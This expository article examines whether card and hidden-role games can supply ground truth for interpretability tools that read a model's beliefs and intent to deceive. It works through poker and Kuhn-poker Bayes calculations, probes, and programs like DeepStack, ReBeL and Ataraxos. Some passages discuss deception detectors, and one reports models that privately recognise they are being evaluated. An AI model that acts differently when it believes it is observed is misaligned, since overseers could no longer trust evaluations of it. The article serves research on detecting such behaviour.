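# Imperfect-information games as tests of whether interpretability tools can read a model's beliefs and intentions to deceive

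## Why look to games with hidden information to check tools that read a model's mind?

In an imperfect-information game, at least one player does not know every card, role or move that has shaped the position. Poker is the standard example, because each player holds cards that nobody else can see. Other examples are Werewolf and Among Us, which combine hidden roles with open discussion, and Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances in which players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on games and machine learning, counts simultaneous moves as imperfect information because each player, when choosing, holds a secret that matters to the others. Chess does not qualify, because both players see the whole board. Backgammon is usually left out too, because its dice make the future uncertain but don't hide any information from either player.

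Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it. Researchers now use some of its tools to draw psychological conclusions, such as that a language model (a network that generates text) believes it is being tested or intends to mislead. These conclusions are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what a network believes. A card game provides part of such a record. The log shows every card, and the rules determine what each player could see. If we also know the opponent's strategy, we can calculate what a player should believe. It is an open question whether this is good enough to grade the tools.

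### One hand of poker

Anna and Ben are playing Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker. Each has two private cards. Five shared cards are dealt face up, first three together and then one at a time, with a round of betting before the first three and after each deal. A player wins the pot by having the better five-card hand at the end or by getting the other player to fold. By the last round, the shared cards are the king of clubs, nine and seven of spades, four of hearts and two of diamonds. Anna holds the king and jack of hearts, so she has a pair of kings. The pot holds 100 chips, and Ben bets 100 more.

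Anna has seen seven of the 52 cards. Ben's two come from the other 45, which leaves 45 × 44 / 2 = 990 possibilities. He might have two more sevens, which would beat her, or the six and five of spades, a worthless hand because the spade he needed never came. These 990 possibilities make up Anna's information set, the game situations she cannot tell apart given what she has seen. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that plays both chess and poker, and illustrates information sets with the same kind of decision. The set has 1,225 members before any shared card appears and averages 1,083 over the four betting rounds, compared with 1 in chess. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2018) gives the same average of 1,083 for two-player poker.

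Ben's bet makes some of the 990 hands more likely than others. Anna's belief is a probability distribution over them, which poker players call Ben's range. To call the bet, she puts in 100 chips, and she wins 200 if her hand is better. If p is the probability that her hand is better, and we ignore ties, calling gains her an average of 200p − 100(1 − p) chips compared with folding, which is positive when p is above one third.

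Whether Anna should call depends on p, which depends on how Ben plays. She should fold her kings if he makes this bet only with strong hands, but calling may be better if he also bets his failed spade draws. Betting the six and five of spades would be a bluff, which is a bet with a weak hand that profits only if a better hand folds. A player who never bluffs reveals his good hands by betting them, and Schmid and colleagues explain that strong play has to avoid leaking private information in this way. Poker programs therefore aim for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In poker, those strategies generally include some bluffs.

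### What the tools can show

Suppose a neural network plays in Anna's place. It receives her cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It then computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer before it outputs an action.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. The usual kind is linear and computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers adjusted in training, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. To probe for Ben's higher card, a researcher would run the network on thousands of hands, store h and the true card for each hand, train the probe on some of the hands, and test it on the rest.

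A good score shows that information about the card is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists several ways a probe can mislead. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the target, a powerful probe may work out the answer itself, and later layers may not use what the probe found. One safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, added a control that suits games well. They trained the same kind of probe directly on the game information in the prompt, to check whether the language model or the probe was making the inference.

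One way to test whether the network uses the information is to delete it. If w is the direction in which the probe reads the card, the researcher replaces h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w, and checks whether the network plays differently. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried deletion on language models and, according to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property it detects matters to the task. As a control, they deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

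Researchers can also use patching, which copies the relevant component of h from one hand into another. If the component comes from a hand where Ben looks strong, and the network now folds where it used to call, the component carries something the decision depends on. Steering is a cruder method that adds a vector to the activations and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. The vector is often the difference between the average activations in two kinds of situation. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence, but warn that a vector that works in one setting may fail in another, and may produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

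All this assumes that the researcher knows what to look for. If she doesn't, she can use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild h as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. It typically does this by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt version, z lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and λ sets how heavily activity is penalised. People or another model then look at the inputs that activate an entry most and give it a label, such as "opponent has raised twice". The label is a hypothesis about the entry, and steering is one way to test it.

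### The missing answer key

Some newer tools describe activations in prose instead of using a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude together. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction, and the trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance.

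Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports signs that Claude thought it was being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. But the tool also invents things. One explanation said the input contained a phrase about a white jacket that was not there. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the input, but rereading won't reveal an error about what Claude believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot validate these measurements against ground truth because the model's beliefs are unobservable.

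The researchers checked indirectly instead. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic. This is some evidence, but a tool that only registered how artificial a text looks would pass the same check. Their evidence is better where the model's output soon reveals the plan. For one couplet, the tool's text pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers edited that text to point to a mouse and turned the edit into a steering vector, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

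Training a model to have a known property, which makes it what researchers call a model organism, does not by itself supply the missing record of what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that this kind of training shapes what a model does, and that finding out whether it has also implanted a belief takes the same uncertain methods as for any other model. The problem applies to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which asked an activation oracle, a copy of the base model further trained to answer questions about activations, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The study took activations from three depths and asked the question with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

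Their wider complaint is that testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest, and labelling either kind requires a claim about what the model believed and wanted. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini maintained this so firmly that they judged the prompt to have changed its belief. If so, a detector that did not flag Gemini's answers as deceptive would be right, but a researcher who had labelled those answers as lies would mark it wrong.

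Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty using a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two often lets an observer guess the third. A biologist can safely assume that a dog wants food, and infer from its behaviour where it thinks the food is. When a language model is in conversation, the observer is unsure of both its beliefs and its desires.

A game supplies part of the triangle of belief, desire and action. The log records the actions, and for a network that learned poker by playing for chips, the payoff is a reasonable first guess at the desire. It is a worse guess for a language model prompted to play poker, which may be playing the part of someone who wants to win. Games also give "belief" a definite meaning. Sobotka and colleagues define a belief as a distribution over the hidden variables that suffices for choosing the best action. The game's environment fixes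 those variables, so the target for a probe is unambiguous. They state that they do not mean belief in the philosophical sense. Still, if a tool cannot recover beliefs in this thin sense, there is little reason to trust it to recover them in a richer one.

### From open boards to hidden cards

Interpretability research on games began with board games. Researchers found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and others recovered the positions of the discs from a network trained only on sequences of Othello moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) separates the finding that probes could decode the Othello board from the finding that altering the decoded information shifted the network's predicted moves accordingly.

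The chess work inspired part of a list of open problems by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of the three critics of deception detectors above. In that part, Nanda asks whether networks that learn by trial and error represent their goals internally, how far they form plans, and whether they ever simulate other agents, especially where several agents interact. The board games he suggests for study are chess, Go and tic-tac-toe, none of which has hidden information.

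That matters for the question about other agents, and even more for beliefs. When the information set has a single member, a correct belief is simply a copy of the position, and a probe that finds the position cannot separate the two. Hidden cards pull them apart. In the hand above there are four different things a tool might claim to have read:

| Target | In the example hand | Record the game offers | How firm it is |
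|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | Ben has the six and five of spades | The deal | Certain |
| Belief | How likely Anna thinks a failed draw is | A calculated probability | Exact, but only for a stated strategy of Ben's |
| Opponent model | Anna expects Ben to bluff too often | Ben's known strategy | Firm if Ben is a program, an estimate if he is human |
| Deceptive intent | Ben bets because he expects Anna to think him strong | At best, a logged plan | Weak: the plan may give the bet and leave out the reason |

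The record of which cards were dealt is the most reliable one available, but also the easiest to misuse. Anna's network has never seen Ben's cards, so its activations can contain only what the visible cards and the betting reveal about them. If a probe identified his cards correctly every time, that would suggest a leak in the experiment. It is better to compare the network's belief with the probability given by Bayes' rule, which the network can match perfectly and still be wrong about the hand in progress.

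Even that probability is only what a player *should* believe. If a probe's reading differs from it, the probe may have misread the network, or it may have correctly read a network that reasons badly. The same problem applies to the opponent model. Ben's strategy shows what an accurate model of him would contain, but Anna's network might have no model of him, only habits that happen to work against players like him.

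Hidden-role games vary in the quality of their records, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) shows by comparing two tests. MafiaScope, built on the game Mafia, asks players after every public statement what they believe about each other's roles and scores their answers against the roles the game engine assigned. WOLF, built on Werewolf, scores the detection of deception against speakers' own reports of whether they were honest, so its answer key comes from the same players who may be lying.

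Logged actions also leave a player's beliefs and intentions uncertain. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell from an action alone what the agent had inferred about the hidden state. If Anna folds, she may think Ben is strong, or she may just dislike risking 100 chips. Ben could likewise make the same bet because he predicted Anna's reaction and wanted to cause it, or because training left him with a habit of betting failed draws, which tends to make money.

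## How is the correct belief about a hidden card calculated?

Texas hold'em has too many hands to work through on paper, so game theorists often use Kuhn poker, which has only three cards: a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K). Ben and Anna each put one chip in the pot and take one card, and neither sees the third. Ben acts first. He can check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. If he bets, Anna can fold and lose her chip, or call by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins the pot. If he checks, Anna can check too, and the higher card wins the two chips in the pot. She can also bet, and then Ben must fold or call. There are six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, so a hand can play out in only 30 ways.

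The mathematician Harold Kuhn worked out all the equilibria in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950). *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives them in the form below, where *a* can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | Ben opens with a bet | Ben calls after checking | Anna bets after a check | Anna calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | a | never | 1/3 | never |
| Q | never | a + 1/3 | never | 1/3 |
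| K | 3a | always | always | always |

An opening bet with J is a bluff, and Ben makes it a third as often as he bets with K. He has infinitely many equilibrium strategies and Anna has one. He loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand with any of his, which Kuhn attributed to his having to act first.

### From a bet to a belief

Suppose Anna holds Q and Ben bets. Before he acted, J and K were equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each card by the chance that Ben would bet with it, then divides by the total:

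P(J | bet) = (½ × a) / (½ × a + ½ × 3a) = 1/4

The *a* cancels, so the answer is the same for every equilibrium in which Ben ever opens with a bet.

If Anna calls, she wins two chips against J and loses two against K. If she folds, she loses one. If p is P(J | bet), calling earns her 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 on average, which is 4p − 1 more than folding. At p = 1/4 the difference is zero, so she has no reason to prefer either action. She calls one time in three because Ben's bluffs break even at that rate.

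If Ben instead bets J half the time and K always, Anna's belief that he holds J becomes ½ / (½ + 1) = 1/3, and calling gains her a third of a chip over folding. If he bets whatever he holds, the belief is 1/2 and calling gains a whole chip. Anna sees the same queen and the same bet in all three cases, but the correct belief differs because Ben's strategy does. The belief is therefore undefined until his strategy is specified. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a paper on agents that cooperate, writes a belief as P(τ | τⁱ, π₀), the probability of the full history τ given what player i has observed and a policy π₀ that everyone has followed so far.

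The correct belief can depend on which equilibrium Ben plays. Suppose he checks and Anna holds Q. The probability that he has J is then (1 − *a*) / (2 − 4*a*). This is 1/2 when *a* is 0 and 1 when *a* is 1/3, because at 1/3 he always bets K, so a check can only mean J. Murgoci and colleagues use 1/3 as their reference. A researcher who used 0 would grade the same probe against 1/2 instead of 1 in this case, and the rules and payoffs don't favour either value of *a*.

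Bayes' rule also breaks down when the stated strategy makes an observation impossible. If *a* is 0, Ben never opens with a bet, so if he does, the formula gives 0/0. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored language models at every decision in five small games, including Kuhn poker. For situations that their reference equilibrium never reaches, they mixed a little uniformly random play into it. That would make J and K equally likely to produce Ben's impossible bet, so the belief would be 1/2. The answer in such situations depends on the researcher's convention, since an equilibrium with any *a* above zero, however small, gives 1/4 instead.

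### Three labels for one hand

Suppose a network trained only against equilibrium opponents plays as Anna against the Ben who bets half the time when he holds J. The network holds Q and faces a bet. A probe on its activations gives a probability of 1/4 that Ben holds J. A researcher could grade the probe against three different labels.

| Label | Value for "Ben has J" | Result for a probe that gives 1/4 |
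|---|---|---|
| Actual card | 1 in a third of such hands, 0 in the rest | No better than chance at telling J hands from K hands |
| Belief given the real opponent | 1/3 | Wrong by 1/12 every time |
| Belief given the training opponents | 1/4 | Exactly right |

The network's input never includes Ben's card, so the probe's output is the same whether he has J or K. Its AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one) is therefore 0.5, the same as guessing. Accuracy is hardly more useful, because probes that give J a probability of 1/10, 1/4 or 1/3 will all predict K and be right two thirds of the time.

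A better score for this purpose is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the probe gave to the card Ben held. Against this Ben, a probe that gives 1/4 scores 0.654 and one that gives 1/3 scores 0.637. The gap is so small that the researcher would need roughly 500 hands of this kind to tell the two probes apart with reasonable confidence.

This score is best when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so researchers can train on actual cards and still end up with probabilities. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a network for dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three players, that learned to estimate where the unseen cards are by training on records of who actually held them. Sobotka and colleagues also trained their card probes on actual cards. However, a probe trained this way can output a probability that the network doesn't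 use. If the researcher trains her probe on hands against the Ben who bluffs half the time, it only has to detect "queen, facing a bet" in the activations to learn to output 1/3, even if the network plays in every respect as though the probability were 1/4. The probe would then match the belief given the real opponent, but the 1/3 would have come from the probe's own training data. A control probe trained directly on the game information would reveal this, because it would also reach 1/3.

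The correct belief given the training opponents is the best guess at what the network has learned, but it is hard to determine for a real program. Murgoci and colleagues, for example, trained the poker network AlphaExploitem against past versions of itself and a set of handmade weak players. As a simpler example, suppose half the training opponents play the equilibrium with *a* = 1/3 and half bet every card. Overall, opponents then bet two thirds of the time with J and always with K, so the correct belief that a bettor holds J is (2/3) / (2/3 + 1) = 2/5. Averaging the beliefs for the two kinds of opponent would give 3/8, which is too low because the opponents who bet every card make more than half of the bets.

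AlphaExploitem also receives a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Its belief should start near the value for the mixture and move towards the value for the real opponent. *Bayes' Bluff* (2012) also applies Bayes' rule to the opponent's strategy. The probability of a strategy, given the record, is proportional to its starting probability times the probability it gives to each hand observed so far.

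How much a player can learn about an opponent's strategy depends on which cards it sees. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) considers a game in which one player always has Q and the other has J or K with equal chance. Suppose Anna has Q and never sees Ben's card after the hand. If he bets J half the time and K always, she sees a bet in 75% of hands. She would see the same if he bet either card 75% of the time, but the correct probability that he has J after a bet is 1/3 for the first strategy and 1/2 for the second. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports a similar condition for Ganzfried's estimation method, FMAP, which converges to the opponent's strategy if no other strategy would produce the same observations and if play reaches every one of the opponent's information sets infinitely often. A researcher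 with the full log can count how often Ben bets each card, so she knows more than the network could. It would therefore be unfair to mark the network down for not arriving at 1/3 on its first hand against a new opponent.

Kingston and colleagues used the equilibrium belief as the label for all four opponents, including one that always bets. They describe it as exact for the equilibrium opponent and a benchmark for the other three, and they acknowledge that correctly modeling the always-bet player counts as an error. For a player holding Q in Kuhn poker, the correct probability that the always-bet opponent holds J is 1/2, but the label is 1/4. They measure error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 to 1, so the correct answer would get an error of 0.25. Their prompt told the models to assume an unexploitable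 opponent, so the label is reasonable for beliefs that a model states on request, but it would be less suitable for a probe of the same model's activations.

Some studies use a label other than a belief about the opponent's cards. *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe to predict equity, a hand's chance of winning as estimated by simulation. In Kuhn poker, Anna's Q beats one of the two cards Ben might hold. If the simulation deals his card at random, her equity is 1/2 whatever he does, and a probe could predict it perfectly from her own card.

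### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule has a second form that is easier to use over a long hand. The odds of J against K are the probability of J divided by the probability of K, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln [P(J | bet) / P(K | bet)] = ln [P(J) / P(K)] + ln [P(bet | J) / P(bet | K)]

With Q in her hand, Anna's log-odds start at 0, which means even odds. A bet from the equilibrium Ben adds ln(1/3), or about −1.10. A bet from the Ben who bluffs half the time adds −0.69, and a bet from the Ben who always bets adds nothing. In a longer game, every action adds its own term. If an opponent bets three times, and each bet is half as likely with a weak hand as with a strong one, the total is −2.08. If the odds began even, they are now one to eight, and the probability of a weak hand is 1/9.

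This form separates the starting belief from the response to evidence, so a researcher can check whether a network responds correctly even if its starting belief was wrong. Sobotka and colleagues test language models this way by comparing each change in a model's log-odds with the term that Bayes' rule would add. Kamel and colleagues argue that addition also suits the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because each layer adds its output to the same list of numbers. If the total log-odds lay along one direction in that list, a linear probe could read it. They offer this as a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to work. The experiment on equity used a nonlinear probe, so it did not test this.

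Log-odds become infinite when a hand is impossible. If Ben never bets with J, a single bet sends the log-odds that he holds J to minus infinity, and a model that still gives J a 1% chance has an infinite error. Kingston and colleagues chose total variation distance partly because their models sometimes gave probability to hands that the equilibrium ruled out.

### What the other player should think

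Bluffing depends on what the opponent thinks the bluffer holds, which is a belief about a belief and can also be calculated. After Ben bets, an onlooker who sees the betting but no cards, and who knows that Ben plays an equilibrium, should give J, Q and K probabilities in proportion to *a*, 0 and 3*a*, which are 1/4, 0 and 3/4. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calculates the same kind of belief for a first player who always checks J and Q and checks K two times in three. After a check, the probabilities of J, Q and K are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. If Anna has Q, she removes it and rescales the rest, leaving 0.6 for J and 0.4 for K.

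Ben can use his own card to estimate Anna's belief more accurately. Suppose he bets J in equilibrium. Anna is equally likely to have Q or K. If she has Q, she should think there is a 1/4 chance he has J. If she has K, she should be certain he has J, because he never bets Q. The correct second-order belief is therefore a distribution over Anna's possible beliefs, in which the average probability she gives to J is 5/8. If he bets K instead, that average is 1/8. A probe for "what Anna thinks Ben has" could therefore partly predict these numbers from Ben's card alone.

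In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) show how to calculate this belief in general. They imagine a game in which each of two players gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In their modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, which makes 156 probabilities. The referee then picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually has. Everyone can then update a shared list of 104 probabilities, one for each of the 52 cards each player might hold. The two games are strategically identical as long as all strategies are common knowledge. Brown and colleagues note that a human opponent does not announce these probabilities.

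If Anna is wrong about how Ben plays, we can't calculate her beliefs from his true strategy. Suppose he never bluffs, but she thinks he plays an equilibrium strategy. If she holds Q and he bets, she gives J a probability of 1/4, when the true probability is 0. The label for her belief about Ben's card has to come from her model of his play, and if the player is a human or a network, the researcher must estimate that model too.

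### Bigger decks and open conversation

In Texas hold'em there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 two-card hands, so a range is a list of 1,326 probabilities. After each action by Ben, Anna multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that he would act that way with it, sets to zero any hand containing a card she can see, and rescales the list so that it sums to 1. In the example with the pair of kings, 990 hands were still possible at the end. Suppose Ben would always bet with the 60 hands that beat her, bet half the time with 40 failed draws, and check with everything else. If he bets, her chance of being ahead is 20/(60 + 20), or 25%, which is below the one third she needs to call. If he bet every failed draw, her chance would be 40/(60 + 40), or 40%, and she should call.

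A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, but finding out what Ben would have done with each of the 990 hands is harder. If Ben is a program, the researcher can run it on each hand and record its action. Sobotka and colleagues did this with language models in a three-player, 20-card version of Kuhn poker. They changed the private card in the opponent's prompt and kept the betting the same.

Some card games have too many possible deals to calculate the correct belief exactly, even when the strategy is known. In a four-player trick-taking game such as bridge, a player with 13 cards can't see the other 39, which could be divided among the other three hands in about 84 quadrillion ways. *Inner-Learning* (2026) describes an engine for such games that tracks only the chance that each card is in each hand. This loses connections between cards, such as when whoever has one card probably has another.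 The engine also treats all legal plays as equally likely, so its beliefs don't account for which plays a good player would choose. The dou dizhu network keeps more of the connections by predicting who holds each card, one card at a time, using its earlier predictions.

Other programs use likelihoods that their designers picked. *CoupVisor* (2026) advises players of Coup, a bluffing game with five roles. It starts each role at a probability of 0.20, multiplies by 10 if the player claims that role and survives a challenge, and multiplies by 0.05 if the player loses the challenge. After rescaling, the probability of the claimed role rises to about 0.71 or falls to about 0.01. Grading a probe against these figures would measure how closely it matches the designers' judgement.

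Free conversation makes this problem much worse. Applying Bayes' rule in Werewolf requires knowing how likely a werewolf and a villager would each be to say a particular sentence, and the rules of the game don't specify either probability. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) handles this by having a language model judge how well a dialogue fits each of the six possible orders in which the other side might rank three items. The program then applies Bayes' rule to those judgements, so the accuracy of the result is limited by how well the language model knows what people tend to say.

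Researchers can calculate the correct belief more accurately when the speaker is a language model. In The Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows a secret word, and each player gives a one-word clue. Sobotka and colleagues changed which player was the chameleon in the speaker's prompt and measured how likely the model was to produce the clue it had given. This is feasible for one word, but for a speech that follows private reasoning, they would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could have ended in the same words. In Werewolf, researchers know from the game's log who the werewolf was, but they can only estimate what a villager should have believed after an hour of argument.

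## What do the strongest poker and Stratego programs contain that could be read?

Some programs that play games with hidden information use Bayes' rule to calculate a range, meaning the probability of each hand a player might hold, and give it to a neural network as an input. A researcher can print that range directly. Other programs give the network only what a player could see, so any belief it has about the hidden cards must be in its activations. Finding that belief would be a real test of an interpretability tool.

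Most strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that approaches an equilibrium by repeatedly playing against itself and shifting towards the actions that would have earned more.

### How regret turns into a strategy

*Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (Začiragić, 2025) describes CFR as three repeated steps. At each information set, the algorithm calculates what each action would have earned. It subtracts what the current strategy earned and adds the difference to that action's running total of regret. It then sets each action's probability in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely.

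Kuhn poker is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose Ben holds the jack and must bet or check, and on the first pass both players make every choice at random. If he bets, he wins 1 chip when Anna folds and loses 2 when she calls, for an average of −0.5. If he checks, Anna checks half the time and he loses 1. She bets the other half, and he loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling, so checking averages −1.25. Choosing between betting and checking at random averages −0.875, so the regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. On the second pass, he therefore always bets the jack.

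By the same arithmetic, Anna now calls every bet with a queen or king, and bets either card after a check. Betting the jack now loses Ben 2 chips, while checking and then folding loses him 1. His current strategy always bets, so it earned −2, and this pass adds 0 to the regret for betting and 1 to the regret for checking. The totals are now 0.375 and 0.625, so on the third pass he bets the jack three times in eight.

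Ben's rate of bluffing has gone from 1/2 to 1 to 3/8. It keeps swinging, but the average over all the passes approaches an equilibrium, in which he bets at most a third of his jacks, even though the algorithm contains no rule about bluffing.

In symbols, the regret for action a at information set I after T passes is

R(I, a) = Σₜ [v(σₜ with a always played at I) − v(σₜ)]

where σₜ is the strategy on pass t and v is the counterfactual value. To get v, the algorithm averages the payoffs over the situations in the information set. It weights each situation by the probability that the deal and the other player's actions would lead to it, leaving out the player's own actions. (In Ben's example these weights are the same on every pass, so omitting them does not affect the result.)

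The belief can be calculated from these weights. When Anna holds the queen and faces a bet, the weights are 1/6 × P(bet | J) for the jack and 1/6 × P(bet | K) for the king. Dividing each by their sum gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule did in the previous section. Anyone who has the finished strategy can repeat the calculation.

### Poker programs that calculate ranges

Texas hold'em has too many information sets to store a strategy for each one. Libratus, a program for the two-player game, and Pluribus, which beat professionals at the six-player game, therefore treat similar hands and similar bets as the same. Each stores a strategy for this simplified game and searches for a better one during play. Neither uses a deep network, so neither has activations to probe, but a researcher can still calculate their ranges from their strategies with Bayes' rule.

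*DeepStack* (2017) describes a program for two-player hold'em that brought neural networks into this method. DeepStack searches a short way ahead with CFR, and a network estimates what the rest of the hand is worth. The network takes the public state of the game and a range for each player, with similar hands grouped together, and outputs counterfactual values for both players. The developers trained the network on randomly generated situations, including random ranges, after solving those situations.

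Between its turns, DeepStack stores its own range and a list of the opponent's counterfactual values. If DeepStack is playing as Ben, the stored range is what an onlooker who knew its strategy should believe about his hand. The program does not use Anna's actual bets to compute either list. The range for Anna that enters the network comes from hypothetical play inside the search, so a probe would not find a model of Anna's own habits.

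ReBeL is the program for which Brown and colleagues devised the imaginary game with a referee and announced probabilities. Its networks receive the shared list from that game, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state. ReBeL learns by playing against itself and uses CFR to search. Začiragić reports that it reached superhuman performance in two-player no-limit hold'em. Student of Games, the chess and poker program of Schmid and colleagues, also gives its network the public state and the ranges.

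ReBeL receives the range as input, so recovering it from the first layer with a probe shows only that the input is present there. But ReBeL can supply labels for testing a different network. A researcher could have that network play against ReBeL, calculate the correct belief about ReBeL's cards after each bet, and compare it with what a probe reads from the network.

An explicit belief could also help researchers check steering. A researcher could double the weight on failed draws in the input range and record how the network's values change. She could then look for a steering vector meant to have the same effect and check whether it produces the same changes. With a language model, researchers usually can't edit the belief directly to find out what a successful intervention should do.

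### Deduction in a game of hidden roles

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) adapted DeepStack's approach to Avalon. In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. One Resistance player, Merlin, knows everyone's role. One spy, the Assassin, can still win the game for the spies at the end by identifying Merlin. Players vote on who goes on each mission, and a spy who goes can secretly make it fail.

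There are 60 ways to assign the roles. The program, DeepRole, keeps a probability for each:

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × c(ρ, h) × Πᵢ πᵢ(ρ, h)

Here ρ is an assignment, h is the public history and b(ρ) is the starting probability of 1/60. The term πᵢ is the probability that player i would have acted as the history requires if ρ were true, and c is 1 if ρ is logically possible given the history and 0 otherwise.

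DeepRole needs c because it calculates each player's probability separately. Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. Resistance players must always support a mission, so if an assignment puts both players in the Resistance, the separate calculations assume that each supported it, and the assignment can keep a positive probability. But at least one of them must be a spy, which rules out 18 of the 60 assignments. This deduction alone raises an onlooker's probability that player 1 is a spy from 2/5 to 4/7, before accounting for the players' strategies.

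The 60 probabilities then go into one of 45 value networks, each for a different stage of the game. One layer of each network gives the Resistance's chance of winning under each assignment, so that layer is readable by design too.

Serrino and colleagues tracked DeepRole's belief in games with people on a website for Avalon players. When DeepRole played for the Resistance with four humans, its probability for the true pair of spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three failed, DeepRole often had not identified the spies. It ignored the chat and took the terms πᵢ from its own strategy, so its belief is correct only for people who play as it does. The belief was apparently still accurate enough to be useful, since DeepRole won 60% of its 80 games with four humans (standard error 5.5 points), compared with 48% for a human in the same seat.

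Some software contains no strategies. In *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025), the game, rather than the player, tracks which hidden identities are logically possible. An extension estimates how likely each identity is for each piece. Such a record is a useful baseline because it shows how much a player could infer from the rules alone.

### When there are too many possibilities to list

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board, and a piece's rank stays hidden until that piece fights. Each player has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so no program can give a network a probability for every arrangement.

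*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*) describes Ataraxos, a program with a separate network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers first trained networks to arrange and move pieces through self-play. They then froze those networks, generated more games, and trained the belief network to give high probability to the opponent's true pieces. The belief network predicts the pieces one at a time, as the researchers' dou dizhu network does with cards. It has 57 million parameters, nearly four times as many as the network that chooses moves.

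Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from the belief network. If it has 20 legal moves, it draws about 50 arrangements, tries every move in each, and plays on until 40 moves have passed. It averages the estimated values of the final positions and shifts its strategy towards the moves that did best. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At that year's world championship it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

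The same approach worked in other games. In Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, the five-player version of Ataraxos got a perfect score in 27% of games without search and 58% when all five players searched. In dou dizhu, Ataraxos beat two earlier programs, PerfectDou and DouZero, by averages of 0.20 and 0.35 points per deal. The researchers plotted how often the dou dizhu belief network correctly predicted who held a card during training, but did not state a final accuracy.

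The belief network gives an estimate of the correct belief, given the training opponents, that can be used to test a probe. It does not show what the move network believes. When Sokota and colleagues trained the move network on random starting arrangements, it improved less, which they attributed partly to the network making bad assumptions about its opponents' hidden pieces. They did not look for those assumptions in the activations.

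A researcher who did look would have to account for what the input already contains. For every square, it includes the probability of each type of piece if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random. It also includes the same calculation from the opponent's point of view. A probe could therefore score fairly well on first-order or second-order beliefs by recovering numbers that the programmers supplied. The belief network's output would be most useful as a label in positions where it is far from these crude estimates.

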